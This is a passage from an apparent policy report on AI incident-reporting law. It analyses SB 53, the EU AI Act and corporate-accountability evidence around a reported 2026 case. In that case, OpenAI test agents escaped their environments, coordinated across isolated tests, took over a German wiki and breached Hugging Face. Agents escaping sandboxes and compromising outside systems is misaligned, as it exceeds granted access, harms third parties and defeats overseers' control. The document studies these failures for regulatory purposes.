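The scope of the duty is also uncertain. Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, though OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. If the duty depends on a released model taking part, the breach was reportable only because of a few dozen agents, and OpenAI might have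 had no duty to report the same damage if it had run the test on the research model alone.

After the notification, the AI Office demanded detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October about security incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were contesting the Act's scope.

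### What a better trigger could have reached

Suppose California had required a report whenever a model reached the internet or another organisation's systems without permission, whether or not anyone was harmed. The 15-day deadline would then have depended entirely on when OpenAI "discovered" the event:

| Date of discovery | Report due | Position relative to the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when an internal team saw unauthorised internet access | 10 June | A month before agents compromised Hugging Face |
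| 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue | 12 July | During the compromise |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its models to the attack | 4 August | Two weeks after OpenAI went public |

Officials would have received a warning they could use only if the deadline ran from the earliest date. The law would then have to treat an event as discovered when any employee sees it, because OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of this event until much later. Shortening the deadline would have helped less, since even a 72-hour limit counted from 20 July would have made the report due two days after the public announcement.

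A precise trigger might also have helped staff understand what they were seeing. An on-call engineer who has to judge whether some odd behaviour is important can easily decide that it isn't. With a list, the engineer only has to check whether the behaviour is on it, and "agents communicating across tests that should be isolated" would have been an easy match on 27 June. OpenAI has adopted a version of this remedy for itself, promising in its technical report to set triggers for escalation according to severity. These will cover attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

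However, the list would not have stopped the test. Someone had to connect what different teams saw in May, June and July, and someone with enough authority had to decide that the tests should not resume on 7 July. A duty to notify the state can give managers a reason to set up a process for this, but they still have to set it up and run it. OpenAI's plan therefore also specifies which teams must respond and who may pause or end the activity. Noticing the breach also depended on internal monitoring, because a legal reporting deadline can't start running until someone at the company has seen the event.

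The extension of SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would have fixed less than it might appear to, because it would cover only threats to other organisations' confidential information. That includes the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had already disclosed, but probably not the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own software service, which was the more useful warning.

Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI made its request, The Next Web reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, nonetheless welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

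### What the outside investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits, and they received more than a thousand transcripts and additional data on request. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

For anyone interested in reporting, the limits on METR's review mattered more than the access it was given. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the week in which the company worked out what had happened. The parties agreed on seven questions, all about the models and the test. METR could not assess the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or how well OpenAI had investigated and responded. It also did not ask whether the behaviour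 was part of a wider pattern.

Most public information about who noticed what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI. METR did not see the company's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms of the inquiry. METR wrote that, unless it said otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

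### Investigations and a lawsuit

Public officials began asking the questions that METR could not. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states told it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Pennsylvania's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a coalition of 15 with similar demands.

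A US Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry led by Josh Hawley. Reuters reported that in a letter of 9 September he asked OpenAI 16 questions, called the decision to keep testing "reckless" and complained that the company had redacted many important details.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI in October. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into other incidents. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

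Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety practices. Both claims rest on broad standards. He did not base the case on SB 53's reporting duty, although only he can enforce that law. The narrow reporting rule therefore didn't protect OpenAI from legal action, but it also gave the company little idea in advance of what the state would expect.

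California wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 for every violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, they would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the orders could cost far more. The complaint names no executives as defendants, though it leaves room to add 100 unnamed parties.

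Bonta's most relevant allegation is that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told his investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. These were not 80 successful attacks. The complaint also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. The company allegedly detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at detecting escapes but was still slow to respond to them.

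OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company pointed to its "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the behaviour. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

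### Did the case show that a mandate is unnecessary?

People who distrust mandates can cite much of what followed the breach. OpenAI disclosed its models' involvement the day after it linked them to the breach, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, although none of these events triggered California's SB 53. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's eventual technical report ran to 37 pages and METR's to 91. If it had applied, SB 53 would have required only one short notice, which the public would not have seen.

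But the detail took five weeks to arrive. At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI published seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's first public statement mentioned none of the signs from May and June.

It was also easy for OpenAI to be candid about the breach. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, told the police and recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. Under the deterrence test, detection was close to certain, so OpenAI would have gained very little by staying silent.

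An incident on a dormant German wiki is a better test of reporting duties, because the site's owner wasn't monitoring it. OpenAI agents took over the wiki in the spring and posted on it about 18,000 times over two months, The Next Web reported. Outside researchers found the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, weeks after the company's leaders had learned of it. The Commission later said it had received an incident report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

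The gap between 27 and 80 incidents supports the same conclusion, if Bonta's figures are correct. Some of the difference may include incidents that OpenAI was still reviewing or considered too minor to publish, but investigators with legal powers still learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. A reporting law with a low enough threshold would have given officials that information without a lawsuit, and would have required the same reports from OpenAI's competitors. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had disclosed no comparable escapes, and nobody outside those companies could tell whether any had occurred.

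## Do detailed rules deter evasion?

A detailed rule makes a breach easier to prove, but it also shows a company how far it can go without committing one. Most research on this trade-off comes from accounting. In those studies, precise standards often led to more aggressive financial reporting, at least when managers were under pressure to meet short-term targets. AI laws complicate the trade-off by letting developers write many of the rules that bind them.

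### What a clear duty adds

If a law requires reports of "serious" incidents, a company that didn't report an event can say it judged the event minor. An official who disagrees has to show that the judgement was unreasonable, which probably means hiring experts and arguing over internal records. Suppose the law instead requires a report within 15 days whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission. The official then doesn't have to challenge the company's judgement of how serious the event was, only to prove that the event happened, that the company knew, and that no report arrived in time.

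Clear rules also make concealment harder to organise. A manager who wants to keep an incident quiet usually needs engineers and lawyers to go along with it. They may agree that an incident wasn't "serious", but they will find it harder to deny model behaviour that is recorded in the logs.

The deterrence test can show how much this is worth if p, the chance of a penalty, is split into two parts. Let d be the chance that the authority detects a hidden incident, and q the chance that it can then prove a breach. A company that cares only about money will hide the incident when

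> G > d × q × F

where G is the gain from silence and F is the penalty. Detailed rules mainly raise q. They do little for d, since a well-designed form can't reveal an incident that nobody has reported.

Research on pollution reporting suggests that deterrence depends heavily on detection. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a study of toxic releases from American plants, found that plants responded to penalties for failing to report a chemical only if regulators could easily monitor it. Models in internal testing are more like the chemicals that are hard to monitor, because most of the evidence is on the developer's machines.

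### The arithmetic under SB 53

This example assumes a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, California's threshold. It also assumes that the state has a one in five chance of detecting a hidden incident, and that a precise rule raises its chance of proving the breach from 50% to 90%. These probabilities are illustrative, but the maximum penalties are real. The European row uses the AI Act's €15 million alternative, about 3% of this company's turnover.

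| Maximum penalty | Expected penalty, vague duty | Expected penalty, precise duty |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, one violation) | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| €15 million (EU AI Act) | €1.5 million | €2.7 million |

The developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than 18 hours of revenue. The expected penalty under the precise duty is about $180,000, or three hours of revenue, and the company would profit from silence if disclosure cost it more than that. If silence were worth $10 million, the penalty would have to exceed about $55 million to deter it at the same odds of being fined. California could reach that sum only by proving 56 separate violations.

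The precise rule multiplies the expected penalty by 1.8 in both rows, which adds $80,000 in California and €1.2 million in Europe. Better drafting therefore adds more deterrence where the penalty is already large. SB 53 has fairly exact deadlines, but the penalty for missing them is very small.

The formula leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. If exposure would cost the company R in lost customers and trust, it will hide the incident when G > d × (R + q × F). With R at $20 million, the expected reputational loss is $4 million, over 20 times the expected fine under the precise duty. A clear rule may raise R, because customers will probably think worse of a company that broke a reporting law than of one that disagreed with officials about the meaning of "serious". But if an event falls outside the rule, the company can truthfully say it had no duty to report, which may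 lower R. Penalties on individual executives would also change the calculation, since the person deciding whether to report would bear some of the loss.

### Staying just outside the line

A company can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, which the legal scholars Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called "creative compliance". It differs from concealment because the company breaks no rule and may hide nothing. There is no breach to prove, so q is zero and no fine can deter it. A larger fine may even encourage it by making it more expensive to break the rule openly.

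Leasing is the standard accounting example of evading a detailed rule. Under an older American standard, a company that rented equipment for 75% or more of its useful life had to record a "capital lease", which put a debt on its balance sheet. A shorter lease could count as an "operating lease", which kept the debt off. For a machine with a useful life of ten years, a lease of seven years and five months covers 74% of that life and falls below the threshold, but the risk to the company is almost the same as with a lease one month longer.

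Companies did respond to the standard in this way. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, cites a 1988 study by Imhoff and Thomas of firms that had relied heavily on capital leases. After the standard came in, those firms' capital leases fell significantly and their operating leases rose.

An AI developer could similarly evade the dense draft rule from the start of this report, which covers a model that acts "outside its assigned environment". The developer could define the assigned environment in every test plan as the whole internet. Its models would be just as dangerous, but that clause would no longer require any reports. A developer could also stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations to stay outside SB 53.

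Legislators can close some of these gaps in advance. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the computing threshold and affiliates' revenue towards the revenue threshold, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting up its training or its business. But each fix makes the law longer, and its drafters have to foresee the method of evasion before a company uses it.

### What accountants do with precise standards

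*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports the most relevant experiment. Experienced preparers of financial statements classified a lease under either a precise or a less precise standard, and with either a strong or a weak audit committee, the board committee that oversees financial reporting. The experiment therefore varied both of the things lawmakers are choosing between. The aggressive choice was to treat the lease as an operating lease, which made the accounts look better.

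| | Weak audit committee | Strong audit committee |
|---|---|---|
| Precise standard | The most aggressive reporting | Less aggressive than with a weak committee |
| Less precise standard | Less aggressive than under the precise standard | No detectable difference from a weak committee |

A strong committee made a difference only when the standard was precise. A likely reason is that preparers can defend a decision under a precise standard by pointing to the threshold ("we were under 75%"), and a strong committee can ask whether the decision also makes sense. Preparers were already cautious under the vaguer standard. Hunter and colleagues report that Agoglia's team traced this caution partly to fear that regulators would second-guess the decision and partly to concern for the lease's economic substance.

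This is evidence against relying on precise rules alone, and some evidence for combining them with board oversight. It doesn't directly support penalties for directors, because the threat of penalties may or may not produce a strong audit committee.

The result also depends on how companies pay their executives. Hunter and colleagues partly repeated the experiment with 135 senior finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh, who had 18 years of experience on average. Each played the controller of a company that was just short of its forecast earnings and could close the gap with an operating lease. The researchers varied whether the standard said "75 percent or more" of the asset's life or "the major part" of it. They also varied whether the executives, who were paid largely in shares, could sell them at any time or had to hold them for at least five years.

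Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely an operating lease) to 10 (definitely a capital lease), so a higher score meant more cautious accounts. Under the vague standard, the average fell from 6.9 with short-term pay to 5.1 with long-term pay. Under the precise standard, it rose by 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Accounts were more cautious under the vague standard when pay was short-term, but more cautious under the precise standard when pay was long-term.

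Hunter and colleagues suggest that staff with a long-term focus worried less about scrutiny of this year's profit and more about keeping debt off the balance sheet, and that vague wording let them do so. They found no sign that fear of regulators explained the choices, so the reason for the original result is less certain than the result itself. A lawmaker's wording could therefore restrain one developer and give another more freedom, depending on what each company's leaders stand to gain and when.

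These were hypothetical decisions, but auditors have described similar behaviour in real companies. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, surveyed 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors recalled 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manipulate its earnings. Managers were more likely to structure transactions around a rule when the standard was precise, and to make attempts without such structuring when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to make managers correct the accounts when an attempt fitted either pattern.

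The survey could cover only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it can't show how much manipulation each type of standard produced overall. It does show a problem for compulsory audits like the one in Illinois. When a developer only just complies with a precise rule, the auditor has little basis for objecting, even if the auditor thinks the result is misleading. A vague rule also makes it hard for the auditor to dispute the developer's own judgement.

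### Rules as a shield in court

Lawyers have argued about whether detailed rules help or hurt people who sue companies. A detailed rule could give plaintiffs a "roadmap", because they can identify the exact requirement the company broke, but it could also protect a company that can show it complied.

Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012), in *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation*, tested both ideas on shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2005 that alleged accounting violations. In 189 of the suits the company had restated its earnings, which amounts to admitting an error, and in 164 it had not, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation*. They also examined 84 restatements that led to no suit, the magazine CFO reports. They rated each accounting standard by its numerical thresholds, exceptions, guidance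 and general level of detail.

Violations of more rules-based accounting standards were less likely to lead to a suit. Once a suit began, the type of standard had no clear link to the outcome. This supports the view that rules shield companies from suits more than the view that rules give plaintiffs a roadmap. That seems odd if rules make breaches easier to prove, but Mergenthaler's explanation is that shareholders must show that managers misstated the accounts intentionally. A company that gets a complicated rule wrong can say it made an honest mistake.

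An AI reporting law can avoid this problem if the authority only has to prove that a report was missing or late. If the penalty depends on intent, a long, complicated rule could protect a developer in the same way.

The suits without restatements more closely resemble hidden AI incidents, because the companies had admitted nothing. Shareholders in those suits mostly alleged breaches of principles-based standards, since they lacked the specific evidence to allege that a company had broken a detailed rule. A precise rule is therefore of limited use to outsiders who can't see the facts it refers to. California's attorney general also relied on broad standards when he sued OpenAI, but he had subpoena powers, and his difficulty was the narrow scope of SB 53.

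Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2016), in *Explaining Rules‐Based Characteristics in U.S. GAAP*, compared five possible reasons for the detail in American accounting standards. Litigation risk and the complexity of the subject explained it more consistently than a wish to restrain opportunistic managers. If AI developers ask for more specific reporting rules, part of their motive may be the protection such rules offer against lawsuits.

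### When companies write their own rules

Under management-based laws, each company sets its specific commitments in its own plan. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), the best-known test of this approach, studied 14 American states that adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The laws required plants to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk.

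Bennear used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants covered by these laws with plants elsewhere. The total weight of toxic chemicals released fell more at covered plants. Those plants were also more likely to take steps to use or create fewer toxic chemicals, which suggests that the plans changed how they operated. But plants reported their own figures to the federal Toxics Release Inventory, and a plant can appear to have cut its releases by reporting less.

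Other studies of management-based approaches to pollution had more mixed results. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed four studies and concluded that the approach can work, but that its benefits are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make it the main form of environmental protection. They say success depends on design, including whether companies must carry out the plans they write, how much outsiders learn, and whether anyone audits the results. They also describe research on paper mills that found managers ranging from "true believers", who went beyond the law, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic duties. Planning laws presumably achieve more with true believers than with laggards.

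Two decades later, Coglianese is more confident about using management-based regulation for AI. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if somebody knows where the road goes, and management-based regulation to a leash, which allows movement but needs a person to hold it. A company would have to document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, act on those risks, and keep checking and revising its plan, which outsiders could audit. A company with a bad record would face closer monitoring, have to disclose more test results, or need the regulator to approve its plan.

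The case for leashes in AI rests largely on the weakness of the alternatives. Environmental regulators could limit emissions from a chimney, so they had less need to trust a factory's plan. Nobody has an equivalent measure of a frontier model's danger, which is a good reason to require plans but also leaves officials with less to check them against. Coglianese and Crum suggest stronger oversight for companies with poor records. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Hugging Face breach did not change OpenAI's duties under the Act.

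SB 53 fines large developers that break their own frameworks, so a developer might keep its ambitious commitments in a separate document from the one it gives the state.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Critics say OpenAI has done this. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for the new laws. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls it a "watered-down version" of the framework.

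The table sets the critics' account of the older framework against the text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, according to Not For Private Gain | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | OpenAI stops further development once a model reaches a critical level in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research. | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless new safeguards reduce it enough. There is no explicit promise to stop development. |
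| Outside experts | OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | It determines threat models, whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether safeguards are sufficient. | Its recommendations inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a risk. |
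| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered. | Covered "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. |

The critics are right that OpenAI promises less on these four subjects in the newer text, but the text isn't weaker everywhere. It has sections on harmful manipulation and on reporting incidents to the authorities, and it commits OpenAI to assessing the framework at least once a year. It also refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for more detail on how OpenAI decides on deployment.

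In announcing its new Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current law. The new framework says that it was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the two documents together describe the company's practices. One ordinary reason to have both is that the laws define catastrophic risk and covered models in particular ways, and a company may want different definitions in its own policy.

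The legal consequences still differ. OpenAI designates the new document as its "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53, so breaking a promise in it can lead to a fine of up to $1 million. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework probably carries no such penalty. A lawyer could argue that the cross-references make some of the older promises enforceable under SB 53, but no court has decided this. California could also treat a broken voluntary promise as misleading the public, as it already does with OpenAI's other safety statements in part of its lawsuit.

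Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Not For Private Gain says the release also raised doubts about whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI published a separate framework for legal purposes. This timing fits the critics' suspicion but doesn't establish a motive, since OpenAI also had to prepare for enforcement of the EU's rules in August.

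The looser wording would make some failures hard to punish. The Frontier Governance Framework says OpenAI has "measures in place to monitor for and report on potential AI safety incidents". OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An official would have trouble showing that this broke the framework, because the framework does not specify which monitors must run on which tests. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the official would first have to show that the breach was one of the "some cases" in which internal models are covered.

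OpenAI did keep some of its less enforceable promises. In August it determined that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met a stricter security standard. The Preparedness Framework seems to have influenced that decision without the threat of a fine. But the framework did not yet specify the safeguards a critical model needs, so OpenAI was choosing the standard while applying it. Not For Private Gain adds that the company had missed its own target of reviewing the framework for an update at least once a year.

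### How far this evidence applies to AI incidents

The accounting studies are better evidence about whether AI developers would slant their reports than about whether they would leave incidents unreported. Participants in the lease experiments had a contract in front of them and had to choose how to label it. A real auditor could have read the same contract, but the authority may not know that an AI incident has happened.

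Incidents are also harder to plan around than leases. A finance department can arrange a 74% lease months in advance, but a developer does not choose when a model escapes. It can choose in advance how broadly to define the model's permissions, which events its monitors record, and who has to be told. A reporting law that fixes only the final trigger leaves all of these choices open to creative compliance.

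Vague standards may work less well for AI than they did in the experiments. Preparers may have been cautious because they expected questions from auditors, regulators and shareholders who understood leases and had seen thousands of them. AI developers face few people with comparable knowledge and access. If an incident is the first of its kind, officials will also have no earlier decision to compare it with.

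On the other hand, novelty may be a reason not to rely on precise rules. Hunter and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Peytcheva in which participants had to say whether a picture showed a duck or a rabbit, and earned more for saying rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, it made no difference whether their instructions were rules or principles. When it was ambiguous, fewer people said rabbit under principles than under rules. The early signs of an AI incident are often ambiguous, as they were at OpenAI in May and June. But classifying a picture is very different from making a decision that could delay a product, and a developer may not realize that it has an incident to classify.

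The pollution results are the hardest to apply to AI developers. Bennear had years of records on thousands of plants and a quantity measured in pounds. There are only a few frontier developers, and researchers would need an independent count of their incidents, from audits or inspections, before they could run a similar test on SB 53.

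## Does holding directors and executives responsible deter misconduct?

Personal responsibility probably deters some misconduct, but no study has established how much. Three legal rules have existed long enough to examine. Delaware courts impose a duty of oversight on directors, American securities law requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and British law holds named managers responsible for specific parts of a bank. All three changed what companies write down, but the evidence that they changed how people behave is weaker. Courts and regulators have punished few people under any of them.

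### The oversight duty in Delaware

The duty dates from 1996, when the Delaware Court of Chancery approved the settlement of a shareholder suit against the directors of Caremark. The health-care company had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. The court thought the shareholders' claims were weak, but added in an aside that directors who made no good-faith attempt to set up an adequate reporting system might, "in theory at least", be liable for the losses that followed (quoted in Pomerantz, 2023).

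The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the theory ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about a failure to file mandatory reports. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the federal government. AmSouth, a bank, had not done so, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The court held that directors breach their duty if they set up no reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance department that briefed the board, and the failure of that system did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

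Bad faith means the directors knew they were not doing their duty, as *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019) explains. Most large Delaware companies also have a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for mere carelessness. Shareholders of Duke Energy, a power company, sued over a spill. According to LexBlog, the court found that the directors were at most guilty of carelessness that the charter excused, and it dismissed the suit.

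### What the ice-cream case added

Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States, sold products contaminated with listeria in 2015. Three people died, and recalling all its products nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak. VanHofwegen notes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that a shareholder alleged none of these reports reached the board. The shareholder had obtained the minutes of that year's board meetings, which never mentioned the reports.

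A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The complaint alleged that the board had no food-safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass on serious warnings. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food-safety regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court did not accept this as proof of oversight, because a company can satisfy inspectors while its directors know nothing about the risk. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) concludes from the ruling that boards need a system for monitoring whatever is "mission critical" to the business. Food safety was mission critical for Blue Bell because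 it made only ice cream.

Blue Bell had detailed rules to follow, but warnings still reached only its managers and not its board. The oversight duty addressed this gap between managers and the board, which the rules had not closed. The duty also applies to privately held companies such as Blue Bell, as Foley & Lardner's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* points out.

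However, the justices decided only that the case could go ahead. They assumed the shareholder's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and never found that the directors had broken the law.

### Why few directors pay

According to Legal Dive, virtually no oversight claim survived a motion to dismiss between the *Caremark* decision and 2019, and only a handful have since. *2024 Caremark Developments*, by Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, also describes the Delaware Court of Chancery as more receptive than it used to be. But the court has still dismissed most of these claims in recent years, according to *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart’s Officers and Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In the Walmart case, which concerned the company's part in the opioid epidemic, the court decided only that the shareholders had not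 sued too late.

Two Delaware cases illustrate when a claim against directors for poor oversight can proceed. In 2019 the Court of Chancery let shareholders of Clovis, a drug developer, pursue a claim that directors had failed to oversee a clinical trial and then allowed the company to mislead investors about how well the drug worked. In 2024 the same court dismissed a claim against the directors of Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, over how it dispensed insulin pens. Managers had kept the board's audit committee informed, and the company changed its software within months of learning about a whistleblower's lawsuit. The shareholders argued that this was not enough and came too late, but the court ruled that even a late and limited response is incompatible with bad faith. According to Hogan Lovells (2024), the court also warned that such suits can do more harm than good.

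By that standard, an AI developer's directors would probably not be held responsible if they received monthly briefings about escaped models and approved a weak fix. They would be at greater risk if they had never asked for such briefings.

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The suit was against McDonald's former head of human resources, over sexual harassment at the company. An officer must look for serious problems, usually only in their own area, and report them upwards. This duty may be more useful for incident reporting than the directors' duty, because a head of safety will see the logs long before a director does. But shareholders must still prove bad faith. About five weeks after the ruling on officers, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings.

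Insurance further weakens the threat. Companies normally advance legal fees to the directors and officers whom shareholders sue. Delaware law doesn't let a company reimburse directors for a settlement they owe to the company itself, but it lets the company buy insurance that covers the payment. These policies typically exclude deliberate wrongdoing only once a final court ruling has found it. Directors therefore have a strong reason to settle before such a ruling, as Boeing's did in 2021 in a settlement paid by insurers. Insurers then bear most of the penalty F in the deterrence test, though a director still loses time and reputation.

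It is hard to say whether the duty of oversight has made boards better at overseeing risks. The court decisions cover a few companies that had already suffered a disaster, and nobody can compare their boards with similar ones that never owed the duty. The change in paperwork is easier to see. Shareholders can demand certain company records before they sue, and a 2025 Delaware law focused that right on formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A board therefore has good reason to show safety on its agenda every quarter, though the minutes may look much the same whether the directors discussed it briefly or at length.

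### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, whose leaders had denied knowing about them. Two of its sections require a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign certifications of its periodic financial reports.

Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer certify in each quarterly and annual report that they have read it and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also certify that they are responsible for the controls that bring important information to them, that they have evaluated those controls, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving managers, however small. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)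 enforces this section through civil penalties.

Section 906 adds a shorter certification that carries criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't comply faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification was wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

Because of the requirement, many chief executives of listed companies now ask their division heads to sign internal certificates, and the division heads ask the same of their own staff. This may bring out problems that would otherwise have stayed at a lower level. It may also just give the chief executive signatures to cite in their own defence.

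Companies changed how they reported profits after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but they partly switched to other ways of reaching their targets. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies increasingly used accounting estimates to make their profits look better until the Act passed, and did so less afterwards. After it passed, they more often changed the business itself to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those methods are harder to challenge because the cuts and sales are real, so the signed accounts are accurate.

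This evidence is correlational, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from executives' signatures. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act applied to listed companies at about the same time, and it also created a new regulator for auditors and required costly tests of internal controls. Enron and its auditor had also just collapsed.

Studies of share prices come closer to isolating the effect of certification. In June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by mid-August. If investors thought the oaths were informative, prices should have moved when companies signed or failed to sign. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no significant reaction to either. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification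 by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose slightly on the day their chiefs certified. Investors may learn more from an oath by a bank's chief because banks are unusually hard for outsiders to assess. That would be encouraging for certification by AI developers, which are also opaque, but a small rise in share prices measures investors' confidence, not the honesty of the accounts.

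### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

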